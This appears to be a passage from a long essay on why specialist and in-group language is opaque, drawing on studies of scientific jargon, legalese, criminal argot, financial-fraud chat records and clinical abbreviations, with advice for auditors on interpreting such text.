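Plavén-Sigray and colleagues considered several explanations for the decline in readability. Papers now have more authors, and abstracts with more authors are harder to read, but readability fell just as steadily among papers with the same number of authors. Science has also become more specialized, which would bring in more technical terms. To separate that effect from general habits of style, the researchers listed 2,138 words that are common in abstracts but belong to no particular subject, such as "furthermore" and "novel". The share of these words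 rose steeply over the years. Growing knowledge can't explain that rise, and neither can economy, since "also" and "new" are shorter and mean the same thing. The researchers call the result "science-ese", an in-group language that scientists share across fields. That fits the membership account, although word counts can't show why scientists chose these words.

Readability scores are a poor measure of the opacity that matters to an auditor. The word "furthermore" lowers the score without obscuring the meaning, while "bed nine", the emergency team's private name for a missed clot, scores about 120, easier than a children's book. Readability still matters even for insiders. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues cite an experiment in which academics understood abstracts better after they were rewritten to be more readable.

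### Newcomers and old members

Better evidence for the membership account comes from a 2013 study by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, which followed individual members of two online beer-reviewing communities over time. According to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, new members first adapt to the way the community writes and then stop adapting. The community's language keeps changing, but older members go on using the words they learned when they were new. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a post on Kilgarriff's blog, reports that members typically stopped adapting a third of the way through their time in the community, whether that was one year or ten. A passage from the study that Nemo (2013) quoted on a mailing list adds that this happened to heavy and light contributors alike, so it wasn't simply a matter of how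 much they had written.

Economy does not easily explain this pattern. If a new term were just more efficient, a member of five years' standing would gain as much from it as a newcomer. Members who are about to leave have less time to benefit from learning a new word, but this would explain the pattern only if they knew they were leaving long before they left. A more plausible explanation is that people who are losing interest in a hobby read fewer reviews and so pick up fewer new words, in which case their language reflects attention as much as belonging.

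The beer reviewers' pattern probably isn't general. *The Status Gradient of Trends in Social Media* (2016) describes a Reddit gaming forum whose users adopted trending words most readily when they first joined, and less and less after that. The study covered words in sudden fashion, which may not follow the same course as lasting conventions, but in both communities the words people used depended partly on how long they had been there. Outside pressure can also change a community's language. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) describes how members of an online community that promoted eating disorders respelled their hashtags to get round a ban.

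If length of membership affects language in workplaces too, two colleagues writing on the same day may use different terms for the same thing, or one may use a term in an older sense and the other in a newer one. An auditor compiling a glossary from one team's notes would then benefit from knowing when each writer joined.

### Jargon and rank

Brown, Anicich and Galinsky tested the status account in nine studies published in 2020, beginning with the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses. Authors at universities ranked lower by *U.S. News & World Report* used more complex language and more acronyms, according to Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers worked. Universities differ in many ways besides rank, so the researchers then manipulated status directly.

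*People use jargon to make up for their low standing* (Warren, 2020) describes two of the experiments. In one, business students entered what they thought was a competition to pitch a start-up, and chose between two prewritten descriptions of the start-up. The jargon version had phrases like "obtain a first mover advantage" where the other had "become one of the first companies to". Some students believed they were competing against recent graduates who had already founded companies, and others against undergraduates. In the first group, 41 per cent chose the jargon version, compared with 29 per cent in the second.

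The jargon phrase is shorter, but both groups chose between the same two texts and neither had to type them, so brevity can't explain the difference between 41 and 29 per cent. It may well be why some of the 29 per cent chose jargon. Even among the lower-status students, most chose plain English, which suggests that status adds to the use of jargon without being its main cause.

In the other experiment, people chatted online in the role of a researcher at a conference. Their notes gave each finding in both jargon and ordinary words, for example "bi-pedal locomotion, or two legged walking movements". Participants playing a researcher from a small community college whom others in the field looked down on used more of the jargon than those playing a respected member of an Ivy League university. A further study asked people why they had chosen a jargon-heavy title for a talk. The lower-status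 participants reported thinking more about how the audience would judge them, and this statistically accounted for their choice.

The effect also appears within a single group of colleagues. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024), a later analysis of conference posters, found that an academic's institution and rank among the co-authors each predicted jargon in the title. It is less clear whether the jargon impresses anyone. Brown, quoted by Columbia Business School, mentions other research by the team in which audiences were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person used them. An auditor might expect a trainee's report to contain more unexplained terms than a senior colleague's, without taking them as a sign that the trainee knows more.

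### Legal language

Legal documents are long as well as opaque, so their opacity is hard to explain as a result of saving words. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of English. The contracts had more rare words, passive verbs, unusual capitalization and centre-embedding (interrupting one clause with another). They then tested how well 184 people understood and remembered extracts with and without these features.

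Centre-embedding harmed recall the most. In one of the researchers' examples, reproduced by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, a sentence begins "In the event that any payment or benefit by the Company" and breaks off for 22 words in brackets that define the term "Total Payments". The reader learns that the payment "would be subject to excise tax" only after the brackets close. The plain version puts the definition after the sentence. Rare words also hurt, and people did better with "landlord" and "tenant" than with "lessor" and "lessee". Passive verbs and capital letters, which style guides often advise against, made no difference to comprehension.

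The original sentence in that example has 47 words and the rewrite has 51, so the embedding saves only four words. It also isn't shorthand in the sense used so far, because the bracket states exactly what "Total Payments" covers. Everything the reader needs is on the page, but in an order that is hard to hold in mind.

Lawyers might be so practised that this doesn't bother them. In 2023 the same researchers gave the test to more than 100 lawyers, and MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports the results:

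| | Share recalled from legalese | Share recalled from plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | about 38% | 45 to 50% |
| Lawyers | about 45% | over 50% |

Lawyers understood legalese better than non-lawyers did, but only about as well as non-lawyers understood plain English. A second group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as better written, just as enforceable and more acceptable to clients, and were more willing to hire whoever wrote them.

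The researchers considered five possible reasons why lawyers write as they do. Lawyers might not notice how hard their documents are for others, or they might want to sound like lawyers to their colleagues. They might be protecting their fees, the content might be too complex for plain words, or they might be copying old contracts. The team concluded that the results ruled out every explanation except copying, but this dismisses the influence of colleagues too quickly. A lawyer who tells a researcher in confidence that plain English is better may still send legalese to a senior partner, for the same reason that the business students picked the jargon pitch.

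Ken Adams, who trains lawyers to draft contracts, raises other objections in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*. The legalese in the one pair of extracts Adams examined was extreme. It included "scienter", which appeared in only 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". Even a lawyer who likes traditional drafting could easily reject such a text. Adams also knows plenty of lawyers who like legalese and write more of it when a clearer alternative is available. These are fair criticisms of the ratings, but an unusually bad extract wouldn't explain the 2022 recall results, in which non-lawyers had particular trouble with centre-embedding.

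### What people write when asked for a law

Laypeople write laws in legalese even without lawyers' training or templates, which suggests that neither explains why lawyers use it. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, asked 200 Americans to write short texts about crimes such as arson and drunk driving. Some texts were laws against the crime, and others were stories about someone who committed it. In the laws, 48.1 per cent of sentences had centre-embedding, compared with 5.8 per cent in the stories.

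Stories and laws differ in content, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 80 people, in which the two tasks were to write a law and to explain the same law to foreign visitors as a tour guide. Centre-embedding appeared in 54.6 per cent of sentences in the laws and 25.7 per cent in the explanations. The gap is much smaller than in the first experiment, which suggests that content accounts for a good part of the difficulty. But people still used the structure twice as often when the text was supposed to be official.

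The first experiment also tested whether centre-embedding comes from revision. Inserting a new condition into an existing sentence takes less effort than reorganizing the paragraph, so a contract that is amended many times might accumulate embedded clauses. Half the time, participants received some of the details only after they had finished a draft. They did not use significantly more centre-embedding than when they had all the details from the start.

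Martínez and colleagues prefer what they call the magic spell hypothesis, which holds that unusual language marks a law as a text that changes what people may do, much as a spell is supposed to change the world. In a pilot study, people rhymed in 58.8 per cent of their sentences when writing a magic spell, but in only 1.8 per cent when describing an event that involved one. The evidence for laws is also compatible with imitation, since everybody has seen legal documents and can copy their style. Imitation would explain how the style persists but not how it began.

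The experiment also doesn't rule out copying as an explanation, because one revision by an amateur is very different from decades of amendments to a firm's standard contract. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* explains that lawyers reuse templates because doing so saves time and seems less risky. This is also a form of economy, but only for the lawyer, who avoids composing a new document while the reader still gets the old one. Copying may help explain why reform has achieved so little. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity* (Martínez, 2024) analysed every law that the US Congress passed between 1951 and 2022 and found that they stayed far more complex than other kinds of text, despite repeated campaigns for plain language.

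Legalese therefore breaks the link between opacity and shared context. When an outsider can't follow "r/o PE", the doctor's colleagues can, and what the outsider lacks is their knowledge. Lawyers have the relevant knowledge and still remember less of a contract in legalese. Testing insiders on an original and a plain rewrite is thus a useful way to find out what has gone wrong. If they do equally well with both, outsiders probably need a key or an expansion. If the insiders also do better with the rewrite, the writing is at fault, and an investigator has no reason to suspect that the difficult passages conceal some private understanding. (Groups that do mean to keep outsiders out are a separate matter.)

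### What precise terms are worth

Technical vocabulary can still be useful. Legal theorists have long argued that the law needs complex language to convey complicated ideas without ambiguity. Gibson's team replies that lawyers could replace many of their terms with more common ones, and unpack the embedded clauses, without changing the meaning. Both sides can be right, because they tend to have different words in mind. "Lessee" means "tenant", so using it adds very little. "Estoppel" names a rule that can stop people from going back on something they have led others to rely on, and courts have spent a long time deciding when it applies. No everyday word means the same thing, so a lawyer who avoided the term would have to restate the rule each time and might get it slightly wrong.

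The harder cases are stock phrases such as "time of the essence" and "indemnify and hold harmless". Many lawyers believe that these have legal consequences and are reluctant to give them up, and Adams Drafting faults the 2023 study for leaving such phrases out. But Adams also lists them among the phrases that cause disputes, so they are evidently less precise than their users think. A term is worth the difficulty it causes when the people who rely on it agree on what it means, and long use within a profession doesn't guarantee that agreement.

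Some precise terms also look like everyday words, so an outsider can miss their technical meaning. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* gives the example of "security", which in law may refer to a share or a bond.

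## Argot: talk meant to exclude, and how investigators read it

A German prisoner of war, Josef Ludwig Blum, ended a letter to his wife by sending greetings to "Schofel and Bock". The censors let the passage through, apparently because they took the words for two people's names. In the speech of Blum's home village in the Black Forest, *schofel* meant "bad" and *bock* meant "hunger", so his wife could understand that the prisoners were starving.

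Blum's words belonged to a relative of Rotwelsch, the old argot of beggars, pedlars and thieves in German-speaking Europe. Blum clearly used them to keep the censors from understanding, but the purpose of an argot is usually harder to establish. Blum's neighbours presumably used the same words with each other when there was no censor to deceive.

### New words for old

In *Anti-Languages*, the linguist Halliday (1976) brought together accounts of sixteenth-century English vagabonds, the Calcutta underworld and Polish prisons. He called each group an anti-society and its speech an anti-language. An anti-society is a society that people set up inside another as a conscious alternative to it.

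In its simplest form, an anti-language replaces old words with new ones and keeps the grammar. It replaces only some words, and the most where the group's life differs most from everyone else's. The English vagabonds had terms for kinds of thief (a "prigger of prancers" stole horses), for tools and for punishments. They built some of their words on "cheat", which meant roughly "thing". A "smelling-cheat" was a nose and a "belly-cheat" an apron, so an outsider who had worked out two or three of these could guess at others.

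Halliday also noticed that such groups have far more words than they need for the things that matter most to them. Bhaktiprasad Mallik, who documented the Calcutta argot in 1972, recorded 21 words for "bomb" and 41 for "police". A few named particular types, but most were synonyms. Halliday's explanation is that speakers compete to be inventive, and that different words for the same thing can express different attitudes to it. Economy can't explain the synonyms, because one short word would be enough and the others are a burden to learn. An investigator who knew only one of the words for "police" could search a pile of letters and wrongly conclude that the writers hardly mentioned the police.

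Other terms had no equivalent in standard Bengali. One meant swallowing a stolen object to avoid detection. *Basti*, ordinarily a sack, meant someone a swindler had cheated with the promise of a job. An outsider would take it for ordinary language, as they would "bed nine", the emergency team's private name for a missed clot.

### Secrecy or belonging

Mallik asked 400 people in the Calcutta underworld why they used its argot. Of the 385 who replied, only 158 (41 per cent) said it was for secrecy, while 132 mentioned its expressive force or treated it as a verbal art. Students in Calcutta also used the argot, which would have made it harder to keep secret.

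Halliday doubts that anti-languages exist for secrecy, though he accepts that thieves sometimes need to talk secretly in front of a victim, and prisoners in front of a guard. His best evidence comes from Adam Podgórecki's study of Polish prisons, where inmates ranked one another as "people" or "suckers" and had an argot called *grypserka*. An inmate could sink to the rank of sucker by selling the language to the police, breaking the rules of verbal contests, or refusing to learn *grypserka*. A group that cared only about secrecy would teach its code to as few people as possible. Demoting inmates who refused to learn it makes more sense if speaking it was part of accepting the prison's hierarchy.

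David Maurer, an American linguist who spent decades interviewing pickpockets, confidence men and other professional criminals, eventually came to a similar view. CrimeReads' *David Maurer, the Dean of Criminal Language* quotes a 1932 wire story in which he said that argot arose so that conversations "might be more guarded". By 1940, in his book on confidence men, he was describing it as a language that professionals used among themselves and did not intend to deceive outsiders. According to The Dish's *Veiled Vocab* (2013), most of his informants were amused by the idea that they fooled people with their lingo. Maurer compared argot to "a union card", which takes years to acquire and is hard to forge.

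The comparison makes sense for confidence men, who generally avoided argot in front of victims. A swindler posing as a banker would ruin the act by talking like a swindler. Argot was more useful for judging whether a stranger from another city had really worked in the trade, and a word list would not have been enough to pass that test. In an introduction to Maurer (1940), *The Big Con*, Luc Sante points out that nobody can properly define a term such as "cackle-bladder" without a full account of its use. (It involved a small bag of blood that a swindler burst in his mouth while pretending to have been shot, so that the victim would flee.)

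Maurer's evidence has a weakness he could hardly have avoided. By his own account, he got his material by talking to confidence men, and those who agreed to talk to a professor were probably the least worried about secrecy. No one can now count how many of them dismissed secrecy as a motive, because he destroyed most of his interview transcripts before he died. Confidence men who avoid argot in front of victims also keep the victims from learning it, whatever their reason for avoiding it.

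Later prison studies have found that argot serves several purposes at once. *Words, Values and Identities* draws on more than 500 argot words collected from 151 male prisoners in Israel to study the inmates' values and ranks. Women in an Indonesian prison told Floranita, Parani and Maharani about coded language that served secrecy, power and solidarity. A word that only members understand can keep outsiders from following a conversation and also identify the speaker as a member. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that people were hiding something in a particular conversation just because they used argot.

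### Officials compile a key

Officials have been writing keys to argot since at least the fifteenth century. Jean Rabustel, the public prosecutor at Dijon, recorded the jargon of a gang who called themselves the Shell. Futility Closet (2019) reproduces some of his entries. The gang called police sergeants *gaffres* and had several words, including *duppe*, for a simple man who knew nothing of their ways. Rabustel also explained whole utterances, such as "Estoffe!", which was a demand for a share of the loot. A longer version threatened to betray anyone who did not pay.

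Rotwelsch has the longest record. Harvard Magazine's *Review of Martin Puchner's "The Language of Thieves"* (2020) describes it as a blend of German with Hebrew, Yiddish, Romani and other languages that was always meant to be secret. The *Liber Vagatorum*, an anonymous book of about 1510, described 28 kinds of fraudulent begging and ended with an alphabetical glossary. Martin Luther reissued it in 1528. In the nineteenth century Friedrich Christian Benedict Avé-Lallemant, the police director of Lübeck, devoted about half of his four-part work on German professional crime (1858–62) to language.

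Günther, in *Das „Rotwelsch" des deutschen Gauners*, an essay based on a 1903 lecture, ranks earlier word lists by where their compilers got the words. He puts first a dictionary produced in 1791 by Konstanzer Hans, a captured robber, because it was the only one by a user of the argot. Official lists based on what criminals had told the authorities come next, such as one from the Baden district of Pfullendorf in 1820. Many others were plagiarized, and a few were deliberate forgeries. English compilers had a commercial motive for distortion. Julie Coleman, a linguist who has studied old dictionaries of prison slang, said in PBS's *How prison languages flourish behind bars* that they were largely salacious and designed to sell. An auditor who finds a ready-made glossary therefore needs to know who supplied the definitions, and glossaries that agree may only have copied one another.

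Avé-Lallemant's own mistake was to trust his theory about where the words came from. In 1863 the Viennese librarian Josef Maria Wagner criticized him for finding Hebrew origins almost everywhere, even in harmless German words. Avé-Lallemant gave Hebrew derivations for *Stoffel*, an oaf, which is short for Christoph, and *Kläffer*, a dog that yaps. A wrong etymology does little damage if the investigator already knows what the word means, but it can mislead someone who uses it to work out an unknown word. In this case it could also encourage readers to blame Jews for the speech of thieves.

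### Whether the opacity is deliberate

Some writers say openly that they are concealing things, as alchemists did with their cover names for substances, but investigators usually have to infer it. They can rarely do so from the text alone, because a private phrase looks the same whether the group coined it to save time, to amuse itself or to shut others out, so they have to look at what the group does around the text.

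Investigators can look for a change in how people talk when an outsider arrives. In the experiment with New York landmarks, people who knew the city helped novices learn the names. People who want to exclude a newcomer will instead switch to terms the newcomer doesn't know or move the conversation elsewhere. The comparison works only if the same people are discussing the same kind of business with and without the outsider present.

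Investigators can also look at what happens after someone exposes a term. The online community that promoted eating disorders respelled its hashtags after a ban. In Rotwelsch, by contrast, Günther reports that very old words remained in everyday use beside new ones, centuries after the first vocabularies appeared in print. This is some evidence that secrecy wasn't the old words' main purpose, but it isn't conclusive, because a farmer who heard them at his door had probably never seen a printed vocabulary. Slang also changes through fashion, so a new word is evidence of concealment only if it appears soon after the old one was exposed.

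The strongest evidence that talk is meant to exclude outsiders is a separate account for them. If a company's staff describe a deal one way to each other and another way to a regulator, and the two descriptions can't both be true, shared context doesn't explain the difference, because colleagues who abbreviate leave things out but don't need a false version.

### Reading a ledger

Drug dealers and bookmakers keep records because they have to know who owes them money. The FBI Laboratory has examiners who specialize in such records. According to the bureau's *Handbook of Forensic Services*, they try to determine what the business sold, in what quantities and at what prices, what customers still owed, and how many people took part. Here is an invented page of the kind they work on, with no headings:

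| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tito | 2 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| 3/9 | Tito | 3 | 36 | 20 | 30 |
| 3/9 | Rena | ½ | 7 | 7 | – |
| 3/15 | Tito | 2 | 24 | 38 | 16 |

The examiner can start by noticing that the fourth column in each of Tito's rows is 12 times the third, which suggests a quantity and a charge of 12 per unit. If the fifth column is what Tito paid, the last column should be the old balance plus the new charge minus the payment. That gives 14 + 36 − 20 = 30 on 9 March and 30 + 24 − 38 = 16 on 15 March, and both results match the last column. Rena paid the equivalent of 14 per unit, which is plausible for a small purchase.

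So the page records sales on credit, but not what was sold. A firewood merchant's accounts would follow the same rule. The "12" might also mean $12, $120 or $1,200. To narrow down the possibilities, the examiner needs prices from the same place and month. If cocaine was selling there for about $1,200 an ounce, the ledger would fit cocaine sales, but it may fit sales of marijuana by the pound equally well. Scales, packaging or a seized delivery could show which drug was sold, and a bank deposit of $3,800 on 15 March would support reading "38" as $3,800.

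Bookmakers' records are easier to test because newspapers print the results of games. American bookmakers commonly collect $110 from a customer who loses a bet that would have won $100. Suppose a customer has five bets marked "1", and the published scores show that he lost three and won two. If "1" means $100, he owes 3 × 110 − 2 × 100 = $130. The examiner can calculate this before looking at the bookmaker's total. A total of 1,300 would mean "1" stood for $1,000, and a total of 95 would mean the examiner had misunderstood something.

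### Enron's private names

In 2000, traders at the energy company Enron had private names for ways of exploiting the rules of California's electricity market. Companies in that market sent schedules of supply and demand to a grid operator, which balanced the two and paid companies for electricity or for relieving overloaded lines. That December, Christian Yoder, a lawyer at Enron, and Stephen Hall, of the law firm Stoel Rives, explained the schemes in a memo to another Enron lawyer. Federal regulators published the memo in May 2002.

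| Name | What Enron's traders did | What the operator could see |
|---|---|---|
| Fat Boy | Overstated their customers' demand, so that the operator would pay for the surplus supply | A schedule in which supply and demand balanced |
| Death Star | Took payment for sending power against the flow on a crowded line, while scheduling it back to its starting point on lines outside the operator's system | Only the part of the loop that seemed to help |
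| Ricochet | Sent California power to a company out of state, then bought it back and sold it to the operator | An export and an apparently separate import |

In the memorandum's example of Fat Boy, Enron schedules 1,000 megawatts of supply for customers who supposedly need all of it. They draw only 500, and the operator pays Enron for the rest.

Investigators could not have worked out that table from the words "Death Star" alone. The names may not have been meant to conceal anything, and they resemble the verbal display that Halliday described. The deception was in the schedules, where Enron gave the operator a false account of demand.

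An insider's explanation still needs checking, and Enron's other lawyers soon took a more favourable view of some of the schemes in a second memorandum. The grid operator searched its own records for transactions that fitted the descriptions. For Fat Boy, it could compare a company's scheduled demand with meter readings. Death Star was harder to detect because half of the loop lay outside the operator's system. Honest trading can produce the same pattern as Ricochet, since a company may export power in the morning and import some later because prices have changed. Transactions found this way are therefore only candidates, and investigators need more evidence about each one. Some of that evidence came from traders, including Timothy Belden, who ran Enron's West Coast trading. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in October 2002 and admitted that the company had submitted false information.

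### Traders' chat and the trades behind it

In November 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion over their foreign-exchange business. Its published notices quote traders' chat messages, explain the terms and present the messages alongside the trades.

Much of the chat concerned "fixes", benchmark exchange rates calculated at a set time each day. A client can agree to buy euros from a bank at the fix before the rate is known. The bank buys the euros beforehand and profits if the fix is higher than the price it paid. According to the notices, "ammo" meant orders that one trader passed to another so the second could trade more at the fix, and "taking out the filth" meant getting rid of orders in the opposite direction.

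If the gloss for "ammo" is right, the position of the trader who receives it should grow. In the authority's example, Citibank began with client orders to buy €83 million at one fix. After messages between traders at several firms, it had €542 million to buy. It then made about three quarters of all purchases on one trading platform in the last half-minute or so and earned a profit of $99,000. The authority called this an attempt to manipulate the rate.

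The notices also contain better evidence than the vocabulary that traders wanted to exclude outsiders. They used code names for clients, which hid the clients' identities from anyone else who read the messages. When one group discussed whether to admit a new member, a trader wrote, "dont want other numpty's in mkt to know". Most of their language was ordinary market jargon, and they kept outsiders away mainly by controlling who was in the chat room.

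Understanding the traders' words did not settle whether they had agreed to fix prices. Four banks pleaded guilty in the United States in 2015 to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. But in October 2018 a New York jury acquitted three London traders from a chat group that had called itself the Cartel. The defence argued that they had exchanged information without agreeing to fix prices.

### Limits on expert interpretation

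An investigator who expects concealment can find it in ordinary speech. *Secret Language as a Weapon of Defense* describes an extreme case from Libya under Italian rule, where scholars influenced by racist criminology set out to document local ways of speaking that they classed as argot. Police officers who interpret recorded calls face a milder form of this temptation.

Suppose a suspect says on the phone, "Bring two shirts on Friday." An agent who already believes the man sells cocaine may tell the jury that "shirts" means kilograms. But someone who wanted shirts would say the same thing, so the agent's reading may rest entirely on that belief. In that case, the jury will hear the belief as if the call had confirmed it. "Bring half a shirt" would be better evidence, since it makes no sense if the man is talking about clothes. A reading of "shirt" that made sense in twenty calls and matched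 what police found at the deliveries would be better still.

US courts allow experts to explain drug slang. The committee notes to the 2000 version of Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, discuss this kind of testimony. A witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they applied it reliably to the facts. Since December 2023, the rule has also stated expressly that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

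In *United States v. Dukagjini* (2003), the federal appeals court in New York reviewed expert testimony from a drug agent who had worked on the investigation. The court accepted his explanations of recognized jargon, but objected that he had also interpreted ambiguous conversations using what he knew from the investigation, including what people had told him out of court. The judges worried that jurors would defer to his view of the facts because of his expertise, and noted that the defence could not cross-examine the people he had relied on. They still upheld the convictions because the other evidence was strong enough.

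Another appeals court had dealt with unfamiliar words a year earlier, in *United States v. Hermanek*. The court accepted an agent's explanation of terms he knew from previous cases. But the prosecution cited only his general experience to support his interpretation of words that were new to him, and did not explain how he had worked out their meanings. The court held that this was not enough, though it too upheld the conviction.

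Other appeals courts have overturned convictions because of how agents interpreted calls for the jury. In *United States v. Grinage* (2004), the court in New York ruled that an agent who told jurors what calls meant in light of the whole investigation had done the jury's job of deciding their meaning. In *United States v. Garcia* (2014), the court in Virginia found that an FBI agent had moved back and forth between testifying as an investigator and as an expert, and that the trial judge had done too little to help the jury tell the two roles apart.

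Together, these decisions mean that an expert should interpret only words that need explaining, say where each meaning comes from, and leave the rest of the conversation to the jury. They do not require experts to write down their interpretations before learning what the police found, although that would be the most direct way to tell whether an interpretation came from the words or from the rest of the case.

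## Clinical notes and the strangers who must read them

Doctors and nurses seldom try to hide the meaning of a patient's notes, but a stranger may find them as hard to follow as secret slang. Hospitals depend on strangers to read the notes. A pharmacist has to fill the prescription, a family doctor takes over when the patient goes home, and in many countries patients can now read them too.

### What the clinic files left out

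The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel read such notes as an outsider. For several years his group studied how the psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. They planned to count how many of all the applicants dropped out at each stage. The clinic gave them its files, and they added a form to each so that staff could log all their dealings with the patient.

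They got much less than they had hoped for, as Garfinkel (1967) recounts in *“Good” organizational reasons for “bad” clinic records*. After a first trial, they decided that the coders needed a degree in sociology, and let them infer what the files did not state. Even so, there were large gaps in the 661 cases:

| What the researchers wanted to know | Stated in the file | Inferred | No information |
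|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducted the intake interview | 99.7% | – | 0.3% |
| Patient's age | 91.2% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Why the clinic turned an applicant down | 71.4% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| Who was in charge of the intake conference | 49.7% | – | 50.3% |
| Patient's occupation | 39.0% | 5.4% | 55.6% |
| Whether the intake conference was planned or improvised | 9.6% | 45.8% | 44.6% |

The researchers gave up entirely on other items, including patients' income, the appointments they missed and the kind of treatment the clinic recommended.

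The files are incomplete partly because some information takes longer to collect. Staff can learn a patient's age and sex almost at a glance, but they need to ask about occupation, and a full work history takes a long conversation. Garfinkel reports that whenever anyone proposed a change to the records, someone asked how much of the nurse's time it would take. Time can't explain every gap, though. Writing down who was in charge of the intake conference takes no longer than writing down who conducted the interview, but half the files lacked the name of the person in charge, while almost none lacked the interviewer's.

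Garfinkel called the gaps "normal, natural troubles", meaning they arose because staff were following the clinic's rules for doing their work properly. Researchers wanted uniform information for purposes that nobody could yet specify, and it's hard to keep busy people motivated to collect it. Staff also couldn't predict when a superior might use the record to check on them, so they had reason to be careful about specifics. If management insisted on more, staff could find informal ways to satisfy the form while getting on with what they considered their real duties.

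The files were bad only for the researchers' intended use. Garfinkel distinguishes two ways of reading them. In what he calls an actuarial reading, an entry should mean the same thing in every file so that it can be counted. In the other, the file is the record of a contract between clinic and patient. Staff write entries because they might later have to show that they treated the patient properly, and people who read the file this way already know how the clinic works. For example, a colleague may recognize "Seen. Will call if needed." as the clinic's usual way of letting go of someone it doesn't want to treat, while a researcher counting rejections will record that the patient left by choice.

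Garfinkel is inferring the staff's motives, and some of the blanks probably have more ordinary causes. Perhaps nobody at the clinic ever needed to look up who ran a conference. But if he is right, clinical staff don't use shorthand only to save effort, and an auditor who opens a file after a complaint is reading notes that the staff wrote with complaints in mind.

Colleagues and researchers can still get different information from the same patient's record, even when it is kept on a computer. In one British general practice, a doctor typed a patient's newly confirmed osteoarthritis into the notes as ordinary text but left it off the coded list of problems, remarking that the patient already had a lot of diagnoses. A researcher counting coded diagnoses would miss the osteoarthritis, though a colleague who read the notes would find it.

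### Why a line is enough for a colleague

*Documents and professional practice: 'bad' organisational reasons for 'good' clinical records*, Christian Heath and Paul Luff's study of British general practice, first published in 1996, reverses Garfinkel's title. The paper cards that doctors kept for each patient often had only a line or two per visit. Heath and Luff argued that such entries work because doctors read the parts of an entry in relation to each other and to earlier entries. If the diagnosis is missing, doctors can usually infer it from the drug. If the next entry gives only a prescription, they can assume that the complaint is the same and that nothing remarkable has happened.

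A card might say "Tired. ?depressed. FBC". Another doctor can see that the writer suspects depression but has ordered a full blood count to check for anaemia first. The computer system that Heath and Luff studied had separate fields for diagnosis and treatment, which made it hard to record a tentative diagnosis like this one. The doctors kept using the paper cards alongside it.

A colleague can infer from an omission that things were as expected, but only if everyone follows the convention of leaving out expected findings. If a doctor forgets to record an abnormal finding, the entry looks exactly like one for a patient who had none, and a colleague who trusts the convention may be misled more easily than an outsider who doesn't know it.

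### How often other staff misread

Abbreviations are easier to test than omissions because researchers can ask people what they mean. They are also common. *Diagnosis decoded* found at least one in 92 per cent of the diagnosis sections of German discharge summaries, where they made up 14.5 per cent of all words. The rarer ones were often specific to one specialty, hospital or even doctor. Writers seldom define their abbreviations. *Interpretation and Misinterpretation of Medical Abbreviations Found in Patient Medical Records* cites a study in which over 90 per cent of surgical notes contained abbreviations and none gave a full definition.

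Sheppard and colleagues (2008) collected abbreviations from children's notes and handover sheets at a British hospital and tested staff on them. Paediatric doctors recognized between 56 and 94 per cent, and other health professionals recognized between 31 and 63 per cent. Most of these other professionals also worked with hospital notes, so general medical knowledge was not enough to understand the abbreviations. On a children's ward, "TOF" can be misread because it may stand for either tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect, or tracheo-oesophageal fistula, an abnormal connection between the windpipe and the gullet.

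Australian researchers have found much the same. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* summarizes their studies:

- In 2011, members of hospital teams correctly interpreted only 43 per cent of common abbreviations from surgical admission notes.
- In 2015, researchers took the six commonest abbreviations in a Sydney hospital's discharge letters and showed them to local family doctors in their original context. Up to 47 per cent of the doctors misinterpreted them.
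- In 2021, a study tested 20 clinically relevant abbreviations on 254 family doctors and 62 junior hospital doctors, and found no consistent interpretation.

The Sydney result is the most worrying, because discharge letters are written for family doctors. The hospital doctors were presumably writing as they did for each other, and the family doctors reading the letters had no chance to ask what they meant.

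### From misreading to harm

A reader who misunderstands an abbreviation may still do the right thing, so recognition tests can't show how often abbreviations harm patients. Brunetti, Santell and Hicks (2007) instead examined medication errors that 682 American health facilities had reported to a national database between 2004 and 2006. The facilities attributed 29,974 of the 643,151 errors, or 4.7 per cent, to abbreviations. The most common was "QD" for "once daily", which accounted for 43 per cent of these errors. A pharmacist can misread it as "QID", four times a day. Four in five of the abbreviation errors arose when someone wrote the prescription.

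Only about 0.3 per cent of the abbreviation errors, or roughly a hundred cases, harmed a patient. This suggests that pharmacists and nurses catch nearly all dangerous abbreviations before the patient gets the drug, but the data can't establish that. Reporting was voluntary, and facilities had to notice that an abbreviation had caused the error. A facility could also report an abbreviation it had forbidden as an error even if everyone understood it. The database covered medication, so it would not include a case where a family doctor misread a diagnosis and failed to arrange a test.

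### Patients

Of the people who read clinical notes, patients are the least familiar with the shorthand, though those with a long illness pick up some of it. Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, tested 60 patients with heart failure at three American hospitals. Half, chosen at random, read clinical text containing ten common abbreviations, and the other half read the same text with the terms written out. On average, the first group understood 62 per cent of the terms and the second 95 per cent.

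| Abbreviation | Understood it | Expansion | Understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| hrs | 93% | hours | 100% |
| pt | 67% | patient | 100% |
| hx | 43% | history | 100% |
| HTN | 23% | hypertension | 97% |
| HF | 20% | heart failure | 100% |
| MI | 37% | myocardial infarction | 53% |

Four in five of the patients who saw "HF" did not recognize it as the name of their own disease. Writing out "heart failure" solved the problem completely. Writing out "MI" helped much less, because many patients don't know that a myocardial infarction is a heart attack. When the full term is itself jargon, patients also need it translated into plain language.

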